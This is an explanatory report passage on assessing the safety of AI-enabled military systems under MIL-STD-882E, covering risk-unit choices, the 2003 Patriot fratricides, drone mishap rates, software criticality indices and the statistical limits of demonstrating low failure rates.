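| One ship for 20 years | 0.06 | B Probable |
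| 20 ships for one year | 0.06 | B Probable |
| 20 ships for 20 years | 1.2 (a 70% chance of at least one) | A Frequent |

The choice of unit can change the risk rating. Firing on a ferry is catastrophic, and the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E rates a catastrophic mishap as a medium risk if it is improbable and a high risk if it is probable. A contractor who wanted a lower rating could quote the figure per contact. The main text of the standard could help justify this choice, because it describes Improbable as generally less than one in a million without naming a unit.

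As worded, however, the levels describe frequency over the life of a single item or across a fleet whose size the assessor should define, not per contact, image or decision. For the patrol ships, the relevant figures are therefore 0.06 for one ship over its 20-year life and 1.2 for the whole fleet over the same period.

Even then, the verbal descriptions don't match the numerical bands. A mishap with a 6% chance of occurring in a ship's life fits the description of Remote, "unlikely but possible". The expected 1.2 mishaps across the fleet also fit Remote, since a mishap is unlikely for any one ship but reasonable to expect somewhere in the fleet. Yet 0.06 falls in the numerical band for Probable, which is described as occurring "several times" in an item's life. Something that occurs several times has an expected number well above 1, so if the descriptions are right, the example bands cannot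 be probabilities over a whole life.

The verbal definitions and numerical bands fit much better with a shorter unit, such as a month. A patrol ship serves for 240 months. One mishap in that time is a rate of about 0.4% a month, which falls in the Occasional band and matches that level's definition, "at some time in its life". Five mishaps would be about 2% a month, which is Probable in both words and numbers. The patrol ships' estimated rate, 0.00025 per ship-month, is Remote in both.

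The month is a suitable unit here only because these ships serve for so long. A missile that flies once would need a different one. MIL-STD-882E allows this, since it requires programmes to document whatever numerical definitions they use. According to the NOSSA briefing, the numbers in the previous edition applied to an individual item, not a fleet, and the edition before that did not specify. A navy should therefore choose the unit before anyone knows the results, and record the expected counts next to the level, as in "Remote; 0.06 in one ship's 20-year life; 1.2 across 20 ships."

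### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Patriot system combined a radar, a computer that classified what the radar detected using criteria people had programmed, and launchers for interceptor missiles. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

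The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began his descent. The battery's display showed the crew a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no response from the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen instantly.

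The British inquiry found that several failures had to coincide. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

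On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database that summarises the official findings, one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake. Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot. Both batteries used the same type of system and the same kind of classification logic, so the second battery's agreement was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed.

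In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reports no deaths or injuries from it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot system's performance and counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units (the Army counted 54 batteries). The units could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and the board concluded that "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents". In military usage, fratricide means killing one's own side or allies.

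The board's figures are 41,000 flights and 60 fire units. If each unit could have observed each flight once, there were 2.46 million opportunities for a mistake. Two shootdowns make a rate of about 0.8 per million, which is Improbable in the numerical bands. The true number of observations is unknown, since no fire unit could see all of Iraq and some would have tracked the same aircraft many times. The rate is about 1 in 20,000 if counted per flight, which is Remote, and 1 in 30 if counted per fire unit, which is Probable.

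The rate changes again if exposure is measured by the number of times a US battery fired. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study of the human factors, counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. The commander of the Army's air defence centre found that rate unacceptable and asked for the study.

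Both the tiny rate and the large one are correct. A pilot flying home wants to know the risk per flight, whereas a battery commander about to launch wants to know how often such a launch hits a friendly aircraft. The rates differ greatly because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. An error that affects one flight in 20,000 produces about two false targets in 41,000 flights, and the batteries faced only nine real targets. A patrol ship has the same problem in waters with many ferries and almost no attack boats.

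The board attributed the accidents to several shortcomings rather than bad luck. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Patriot, the airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's air defence ships also shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley adds that operational tests had already shown that the computer could misclassify targets, but the operators' training did not include this information. People had seen the failures before the war, but the exposure in Iraq was far larger than in any exercise.

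The board recommended fixing the identification system, sharing more information, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over firing. In terms of the patrol-ship chain, the first three would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look hostile, and the last would reduce the share of those aircraft that a battery fires on. The board nonetheless judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life.

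### Mishap rates of uncrewed aircraft

A new system has no mishap record, so assessors often start with a base rate, the frequency of mishaps among similar systems already in use. Uncrewed aircraft have one of the longest public records of any partly automated military system. The US Air Force publishes their rate of Class A mishaps, the deadliest and costliest category, per 100,000 flight hours.

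These rates have fallen a long way. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the crewed U-2 spy plane. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that mishap rates for all three of the service's main drone types started high, dropped sharply as operators gained practice and flight hours grew, and then levelled out. In fiscal 2017, the MQ-9 Reaper had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 flight hours, or 1.4 per 100,000.

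The decline has not continued every year. The Class A rate for all the service's uncrewed aircraft was 2.91 in fiscal 2023, the highest since fiscal 2016, when it was 3.58, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). Six MQ-9s were among the aircraft destroyed in fiscal 2023. Some of the year-to-year change is probably chance, because with a count as low as four, one more crash raises the rate by a quarter.

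If the Air Force plans a new drone that will fly 20,000 hours a year, it should expect about 0.6 Class A mishaps a year at the 2023 rate. At the early Predator's rate, it would lose nearly three aircraft a year. The early Predator's rate is the better guide to a new type's first years, so an assessor who uses a mature fleet's rate will make an initial estimate that is too low.

Severity also needs its own base rate. *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (Air Force Times, 2022) reports 0.94 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for crewed aircraft in fiscal 2021, about a third of the uncrewed rate for 2023. But a crash with nobody aboard usually causes no deaths. For Class B mishaps, the next category down, the crewed rate was higher in 2023, at 1.95 compared with 0.23 for uncrewed aircraft. In the compound Poisson model, both λ and the distribution of losses differ between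 the two groups.

The main weakness of these figures for AI is that they count only crashes and serious damage to aircraft. A drone can destroy the wrong lorry because of an error in its recognition software and still land safely, which leaves the crash rate unchanged. Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure for such software, which may examine two objects in an hour over open sea and thousands in an hour over a city.

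An assessor also can't assume that the early decline in drone accident rates will repeat with AI. Air Force drones became safer partly because their operators gained practice. A learned model doesn't improve with flight hours unless its developers retrain it. A retrained model may make mistakes that the old one did not, so hours flown with the old version are only partial evidence about the new one.

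The mishap record remains useful for the parts of a drone that AI does not change, such as the engine and airframe. Suppose investigators traced a third of the fleet's 2.91 mishaps per 100,000 hours to remote pilots (a hypothetical share), and a new drone replaces those pilots with a learned controller. Engineers could keep the rate of about 1.9 for everything else, but they would need a new figure for the controller to replace the pilots' 1.0. If their tests could show only that the controller causes fewer than 10 mishaps per 100,000 hours, they could claim only that the whole aircraft's rate is below about 12, an upper limit about four times the existing fleet's rate.

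## Why software is rated by its control over hazards instead of a failure probability

Engineers can use fleet records to estimate how often a drone's engine will fail, but MIL-STD-882E says that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Developers usually write software for one application, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability with the methods they use for hardware.

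Hardware wears out, so the failure times of a thousand identical pumps help to predict those of the next thousand. A software fault is in the code from the first day and causes an error whenever a triggering input arrives, so the failure rate depends on how often the system receives such inputs rather than on wear.

The standard therefore bases the initial rating of software on the software's degree of control over hazardous hardware instead of on probability. Assessors combine that degree of control with the severity of the possible mishap to determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do.

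The claim about missing data applies less well to learned software than to hand-written code. Testers can show the patrol ships' classifier 10,000 labelled pictures and count its mistakes, which gives them the kind of error rate that few conventional programs have. But that rate may not hold at sea. Devoid and Middendorf (2024), engineers at the US contractor A-P-T Research, write in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine. They warn that even a slight change in operating conditions can greatly alter a model's success rate.

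### Functional hazard analysis

The rating starts with a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list every function of a system and ask what would happen if each went wrong. MIL-STD-882E recommends completing a first version as early as possible in the design. The analysis is optional unless the contract specifies it, but the software tables that use its results apply by default.

On the patrol ships, the analysis would run as follows:

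1. Engineers break the system into components and describe what each one does and what passes between them. The camera sends pictures to the classifier, which sends labels to a display on the bridge.
2. They consider how each function could fail. The classifier might give no label, a wrong label, or a label that arrives after the captain has decided. It might also attach one vessel's label to another.
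3. They trace each failure to its next effect and then to the final mishap, and grade the severity. A false "hostile" label misleads the watch officer and could end with a shell hitting a ferry, which is catastrophic.
4. They decide whether hardware, software or people will perform each function, and assign each software function to the module that will contain it.
5. They give every software function that affects safety a control category and a criticality index.
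6. They write requirements that would remove the hazard or reduce the risk. One might be that the display always shows the camera picture next to a "hostile" label.

The contractor has to update the analysis when the system's design or use changes. If the navy later connects the classifier to a gun, the old rating no longer applies, even if the model is the same.

### The five control categories

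A software control category is a grade for how directly a software function controls a hazard and how much chance anyone has to intervene. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What the software does | Patrol-ship example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned and safe way to detect a fault and intervene | A gun that fires as soon as the classifier says "hostile" |
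| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap | A gun that waits 20 seconds, during which a separate device can block it |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for decisions, with independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | A label that the crew checks by eye and by radio |
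| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | A traffic summary for planning the next day's patrol |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | A count of contacts for a monthly report |

A lower category number means the software has more control. The category doesn't measure how good the software is, so an excellent model and a poor one get the same category if they do the same job in the same system.

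### The criticality index and the work it requires

The software criticality index combines the control category with the severity category. It runs from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
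| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard assigns each index a level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks that developers must complete for the function. It also sets the risk level that a programme must record if it does not specify or complete those tasks.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is missing or incomplete |
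|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

A programme manager who receives one of these default risk levels can either pay for the missing work or leave it undone and prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept the risk. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

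According to the standard's guidance, an index of 1 means that the function needs more resources for analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. The guidance also states that the matrix does not account for how likely a software-caused mishap is.

### The patrol-ship classifier, rated twice

On the existing ships, the label on the display is safety-critical information, and the crew's visual and radio checks act as independent safeguards. This puts the classifier in category 3. If the navy connected the same classifier to a gun that fires at any "hostile" contact within two miles, before anyone can intervene, the classifier would move to category 1.

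| | Display with independent checks | Trigger for automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | 3 | 1 |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Work required | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| Risk level if the work is incomplete | Serious | High |

A 20-second delay could move the automatic gun to category 2, but it would not reduce the work, because software in that category still gets an index of 1 if the possible mishap is catastrophic. To return to an index of 2, the navy would have to require a person to complete each firing command and keep independent safeguards against a wrong command.

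The display's rating depends on whether its safeguards are independent. In thick fog, the visual checks fail together, so the case for category 3 is weak. A cautious assessor would then treat the display as category 2, with an index of 1. The navy could avoid this rating by switching off the "hostile" label in fog. Category 4 would require less work, but it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps.

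The index differs by only one step between the two versions, but the expected number of wrong shots differs far more. In the earlier invented figures, the fleet's classifiers produce 120 false "hostile" labels a year, and the crews' checks reduce these to 0.06 wrong shots a year. If a tenth of the falsely labelled vessels came within range of an automatic gun, the fleet would fire on 12 civilian vessels a year, 200 times as many as with the crews' checks.

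Once the developers have done the required work, an assessor still has to assign a risk level to any defects they found. An optional appendix to the standard offers a method for doing this by counting the remaining barriers. A defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap is a High risk. The risk is Serious if one independent interlock or human action could still prevent the mishap, Medium if there are two, and Low if there are three.

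Suppose tests show that the classifier labels one type of ferry as hostile. On the existing ships, visual checks by the officer and the captain, plus the radio call, would make this a Low risk. In fog, only the radio call remains, so the same defect is a Serious risk. This method is quick, but it ignores how often each barrier fails, so an officer who misses 5% of false labels counts the same as one who misses half.

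### Code analysis and the Navy's sandbox

Learned software causes the most trouble in the code analysis required for index 1. One established technique is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The earlier hand-written rule, with conditions on transponder, speed and registration, needs only four test contacts, one that meets all three conditions and three that each fail a different one.

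A neural network has no such conditions to test. Its code performs much the same multiplications and additions on every picture, and the learned numbers determine the label. Testers might run nearly every line of code with one picture of a ferry and still learn almost nothing about how the network will label the next ferry. Testing every possible picture is also impossible, since there are more than 10^24,000 possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades.

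In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) conclude that developers probably could not complete the full tasks for a learned function with an index of 1. All three worked at Navy warfare centres, and NOSSA funded their research. They argue that until better analysis methods exist, the most effective remedy is to reduce what the AI controls, with category 3 as the goal for catastrophic hazards. They concede that reducing control is harder for AI than for other software, because the AI is often the only part of the system that examines the data.

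To find gaps in the existing methods, the engineers designed a fictional system in a "sandbox", a development environment outside any real weapons programme. Two robots must deliver hazardous packages to one recipient at the same moment, travelling by pickup truck and then on foot. A mission planner chooses the robots and their routes. Near the destination, a neural network recognises the recipient from the side and takes over navigation. Delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. The engineers call this network a "seeker", the usual word for a missile's homing device, so the packages may represent warheads.

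The team found that the functional hazard analysis could identify critical functions without any change, because severity, control category and index do not depend on whether a function contains AI. It proposed three extra columns for the analysis table:

- **Type of function.** A function scores one point if its developers relied on approximations such as simulated data, and another if their data were only a sample of the cases it could meet. Any score above zero calls for special analysis.
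- **Need for AI.** The developers explain why conventional code could not do the job, perhaps after dividing the cases into simpler groups.
- **Need for autonomy.** They explain why a person or a conventional device cannot check the function. If no check is possible, they document its weaknesses, its expected success rate and the sources of its training data.

The patrol ships' classifier would score at least one point, since nobody can photograph every vessel it will encounter. Almost any learned model would too, so the score works mainly as a yes-or-no test. The question about autonomy affects the design more, because answering it honestly could lead designers to restore a human check between the classifier's label and the gun firing.

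Nagy and colleagues also propose questions for the subsystem hazard analysis, which examines the inside of a function. Some questions are about corrupted inputs. For example, if a patrol ship's transponder receiver fails, the ship will receive no signals from ferries, and a classifier trained only on data from working receivers may treat the missing signals as a sign of hostility. The assessor would ask whether the developers need training examples with the signal missing, whether they can get enough of them, and whether simulated examples would resemble a real fault. Other questions are about how the developers gathered and organised the training data.

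When the paper appeared, the team had finished the design analysis of the sandbox's AI functions but not their implementation. The paper offers well-chosen questions but does not test whether programmes that answer them build safer models.

### AI-specific rigor tasks and the unfinished standard

Nagy then set out 14 rigor tasks for AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes them as covering five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence a programme needs in the AI function. Each task consists of questions or considerations that help developers judge the function's safety and reliability.

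The tasks recur from stage to stage, with each stage in Nagy (2022), *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, using between four and nine of the 14. A CDRL is the part of a contract that lists the documents a contractor must deliver. Nagy proposes that one of these documents be an AI development plan based on the first nine tasks, which would give the buyer a contractual right to see the answers.

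The Air Force had tried to add AI to the standard itself. The cover letter to a January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, quoted by Green, called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft added AI to the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its planned AI criticality matrix and AI criticality index were still under development.

In February 2021, defence standardisation officials decided to set up the joint working group that reviewed MIL-STD-882E, according to a Department of Defense briefing. The group's options included cancelling the standard. In October 2023, Green listed possible updates, including rigor tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data. MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 was still the current edition in mid-2026.

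Outside government, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes that military programmes borrow from the car industry's standard, because the military standard barely defines how analysis should vary with the level of risk. This is a particular problem for AI. The tables require "analysis of design" for an index of 2, which one programme could satisfy with a diagram of the network while another examined the training data ship by ship.

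### The Army's adapted assessment

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to revise its own software safety regulation rather than wait for a new standard, according to Mutuel's 2024 briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. The revision covers the criteria for severity and control, the choice of rigor tasks, the assessment of problem reports and the rules for software changes. The office expected requests to certify systems ranging from simple assistants to AI that makes decisions a human can override, but not AI whose decisions nobody could override.

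The Army's main addition is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they identify commands that would be unsafe in a given situation and work out what could cause each one.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the order to fire a patrol ship's gun, they would be:

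- nobody gives the order, and an attack boat reaches the ship;
- someone gives the order against a ferry;
- the order comes too early, before a fishing boat has had time to answer the radio;
- the firing goes on too long, after the other vessel has surrendered.

In the last case, the classifier may have been right when it labelled the vessel hostile, and the gun may have worked perfectly. A search for faulty components could miss the hazard, because the system lacks a way to tell the gun crew that the situation has changed. Mutuel reports that analysts who applied STPA to the Army's planned new helicopters and associated drones discovered missing interfaces and generated new test cases, but does not say how many. Mutuel calls such methods "an avenue but not a complete solution", and they do not produce a failure rate either.

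Devoid and Middendorf keep the level of rigor but use it to set the depth of four analyses, which cover the data, the model, the conditions of use and the AI's role in the wider system. They recommend two main remedies: better data sets and "guardrails", which are usually conventional software controls that block outputs outside set limits. A guardrail on the patrol ships could withhold the "hostile" label from any vessel longer than 100 metres. It would protect large ferries however badly the model had learned, but it would also protect enemy warships above that length.

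The two engineers justify a separate process for AI partly by saying that its results are nondeterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. This overstates the problem for an ordinary trained classifier, which can be set up to always give the same picture the same label. The harder problem is that nobody can reliably predict how it will label a slightly different picture.

### Whether completed tasks are evidence of safety

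Two contractors could complete the same tasks required for an index of 2 and deliver classifiers with very different error rates. Suppose one classifier wrongly labels 1 contact in 1,000 as hostile and the other 1 in 100. If the crews made the same checks in both cases, the fleet would fire on 0.06 civilian vessels a year with the first classifier and 0.6 with the second.

Reviewing conventional code can lower its failure rate, because correcting a wrong condition prevents every failure it would have caused. A learned model's errors come largely from its data and training, so a reviewer could check every line of code without finding them. Tasks that examine the data address these errors more directly, but neither Nagy and colleagues' paper nor Mutuel's briefing compares the error rates of models developed with and without those tasks.

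The standard's case for rigor is also weaker for learned software. According to the standard, the tasks increase confidence that software will perform as its requirements specify. But a learned classifier has few written requirements, so its developers can confirm that it meets them all and still know little about how it will label an unfamiliar ferry.

Defenders of the approach can reply that it is not meant to estimate a failure rate. If the standard required a probability for every function, contractors would have to guess it before writing any code. An assessor can determine the control category from the design by checking whether a person must complete the firing command before the gun fires. The category is therefore known while the design is still easy to change, and the most work goes to the functions that could do the most harm with the least chance of interruption. The approach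 also gives programmes a reason to add independent checks, which may do more for safety than a small improvement in the model.

Some safety engineers distrust failure probabilities. Green lists lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time can still contribute to an attack on the wrong target if the display puts its label beside the wrong vessel.

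These are good reasons to use the index for planning work, but a probability is still needed later. The official who accepts the risk of shelling a ferry receives a severity category and a probability level for that mishap, and someone has to choose the level. If the safety team writes "Improbable" because the developers finished their tasks, it is still inventing a probability.

The team can do better with a learned classifier because it can measure the classifier's errors directly. Nagy and colleagues ask for an expected success rate when no independent check is possible, and Devoid and Middendorf accept that test results can sometimes serve as a probability. The patrol-ship team could report the rate of false "hostile" labels separately for clear weather, fog and darkness, with the number of contacts used to calculate each rate. Without such measurements, it should state that the probability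 level is a judgement, no matter how many tasks the developers have completed.

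## What a test record can show about a failure rate

The number of trials determines how much a test can show about a classifier. Finding no false "hostile" labels is weak evidence of a low error rate after 50 contacts but strong evidence after 50,000. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a given test.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose the patrol ships' classifier puts a false "hostile" label on any contact with probability p, whatever happened on the contacts before. The chance of one contact passing without that error is 1 − p, and the chance of n contacts passing is (1 − p)^n. To reject a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean contacts that:

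(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 contacts and the approximation gives 3,000.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, the classifier would get through 3,000 contacts without a failure at most one time in 20. The probability that this classifier's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

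A single failure does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. The table gives the number of contacts needed to reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 when testers allow some failures. The last column shows how often a classifier ten times better than the requirement would pass.

| Failures allowed | Contacts needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
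| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 99.9% |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it would reject a quarter of these very good classifiers. The navy should also fix the number of allowed failures in advance. If testers begin with 3,000 contacts and extend the test each time the classifier fails, a bad classifier gets several chances to pass, and its total probability of passing rises above 5%.

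The wrong shots themselves are much too rare to test this way. The earlier invented figures give 5 wrong shots in 10 million contacts, so the navy would need about 6 million contacts without a wrong shot to reject a rate that high. At 120,000 contacts a year, the whole fleet would take 50 years to reach that number. Even if the ships fired no wrong shots in their 20-year lives, the navy could exclude only rates above 0.15 a year, or three in those 20 years. The navy therefore still has to estimate the rate of wrong shots step by step from the false labels.

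### What breaks when an assumption fails

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that they come from the operational profile (the mix of conditions in real use), that the model stays the same, and that someone can reliably recognise a failure.

Test pictures are often not independent because they come in groups. Suppose the 3,000 pictures show only 100 vessels, with 30 video frames of each, and the classifier gets either all of a vessel's frames right or all of them wrong. The navy then has only 100 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above 3%.

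Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Its model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure is followed by another. If that chance is 90% for the patrol ships, failures come in runs of ten on average. There are then a tenth as many runs as failures, so a test is far more likely to miss them all, and 3,000 contacts without a failure exclude only rates above about 1 in 100.

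Salako and Zhao show that, in certain cases, once an assessor allows for such clustering, a record with no failures can give less confidence than a record with some. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a record with no failures could mean either that failures are rare or that the test never reached a cluster of them. Assuming independence can produce an overoptimistic claim but doesn't always, and an assessor can't tell in advance whether it will.

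The trials must also match real use, and Kroll and Berzins warn that performance in the field falls below laboratory estimates. Even a representative sample may contain too few of the hardest cases. If 5% of the 3,000 contacts are in fog, testers have only 150 trials in fog, which can rule out only failure rates above 2%. They would need 3,000 contacts in fog to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in those conditions.

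Every retrained model needs a new test record. If the classifier fails on contact 2,500 and developers retrain it, the earlier successes don't count toward the new model's record. Suppose the navy retrains every three months. The fleet meets 30,000 contacts in that time, so even a record with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000 for that version.

Running the old test pictures through the new model can recover part of the lost evidence, provided the developers did not train on those pictures. They have a strong incentive to train on them, because the pictures that caused failures are the most useful for training. A navy could keep a sealed set of pictures, but if developers use scores on that set to choose between versions, they will gradually fit the model to it. The safest approach is to collect new contacts for each important release.

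Testers also need a reliable way to decide which labels are wrong. If reviewers miss one wrong label in five, 3,000 contacts with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 800. Reviewers who see the classifier's answer before judging a picture may miss more. Reviewers can also make a test impossible to pass by reporting failures that didn't happen. If they do this once in 1,000 contacts, even a perfect classifier would seem to fail about 30 times in the 30,000 contacts needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

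### Very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing aircraft controls and similar systems would need. They assumed, as in the calculation for the patrol ships, that a program fails on each input with the same probability. In their example, the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. At ten inputs a second, that allows about 3 failures per million billion inputs. One copy of the program would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a convincing test would take longer.

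Fixing bugs during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli examined an earlier experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, and the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. A line fitted to these figures implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Each bug would be rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the improvement continues at the same pace far beyond the data.

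Combining several programs can lower the failure rate, but confirming the lower rate takes as many tests as it would for a single program. If two classifiers each give a false "hostile" label on 1 contact in 1,000 and fail independently, both will be wrong on only 1 contact in a million. To confirm that figure, the navy would need 3 million contacts without a shared failure. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Classifiers trained on similar pictures of the same coast could easily share a weakness too.

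Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but run quickly in a test. If a program gets one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. The patrol ships' classifier partly fits this exception. At ten pictures a second, a computer could run it on 6 million stored pictures in a week, but the navy would still have to collect pictures of 6 million independent contacts and find out what each vessel really was. The test also wouldn't involve any crews, so it could measure false labels but not wrong shots.

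Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, including good development practice and experience with earlier products. Such evidence can support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extremely low failure rates. They see the main obstacle as a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot remedy. Designers might achieve an extremely low failure rate, but nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

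According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international civil standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These limits apply to very demanding targets. An ordinary test can easily verify a false-label rate of 1 in 1,000, and also 1 in 10,000 if the navy can collect and check 30,000 contacts. Designers should therefore ensure that the ship's safety does not depend on a classifier failing only once in a billion contacts.

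### The Sizewell B reactor

British nuclear engineers faced this choice in the early 1990s when they sought a licence for the Sizewell B power station. Software ran the primary protection system, which had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the case.

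The original requirement was that the software should fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a simpler hardware backup system, so engineers reviewed how reliable each system had to be. They found that the software could fail on as many as 1 demand in 1,000, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the backup. The regulators accepted this less strict requirement based on the development process and extensive analysis of the program.

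Engineers tested the software statistically only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported, with high confidence, a failure rate no higher than 1 in 1,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues calculate that supporting that rate at 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without failure, while the original requirement of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 46,000. The crews' checks by eye and by radio similarly let the navy set a less strict requirement for its classifier, at least in clear weather.

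### Using evidence from before the test

The failure-free bound uses only the test record. An assessor may also know that the same model performed well on another ship, or that a similar classifier has a long service record. The assessor can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. The first step is to choose a "prior" distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the trials. After n clean trials, the assessor multiplies the plausibility of each rate p by (1 − p)^n and rescales the results so they add up to one. High failure rates lose most of their plausibility because they make a clean run unlikely.

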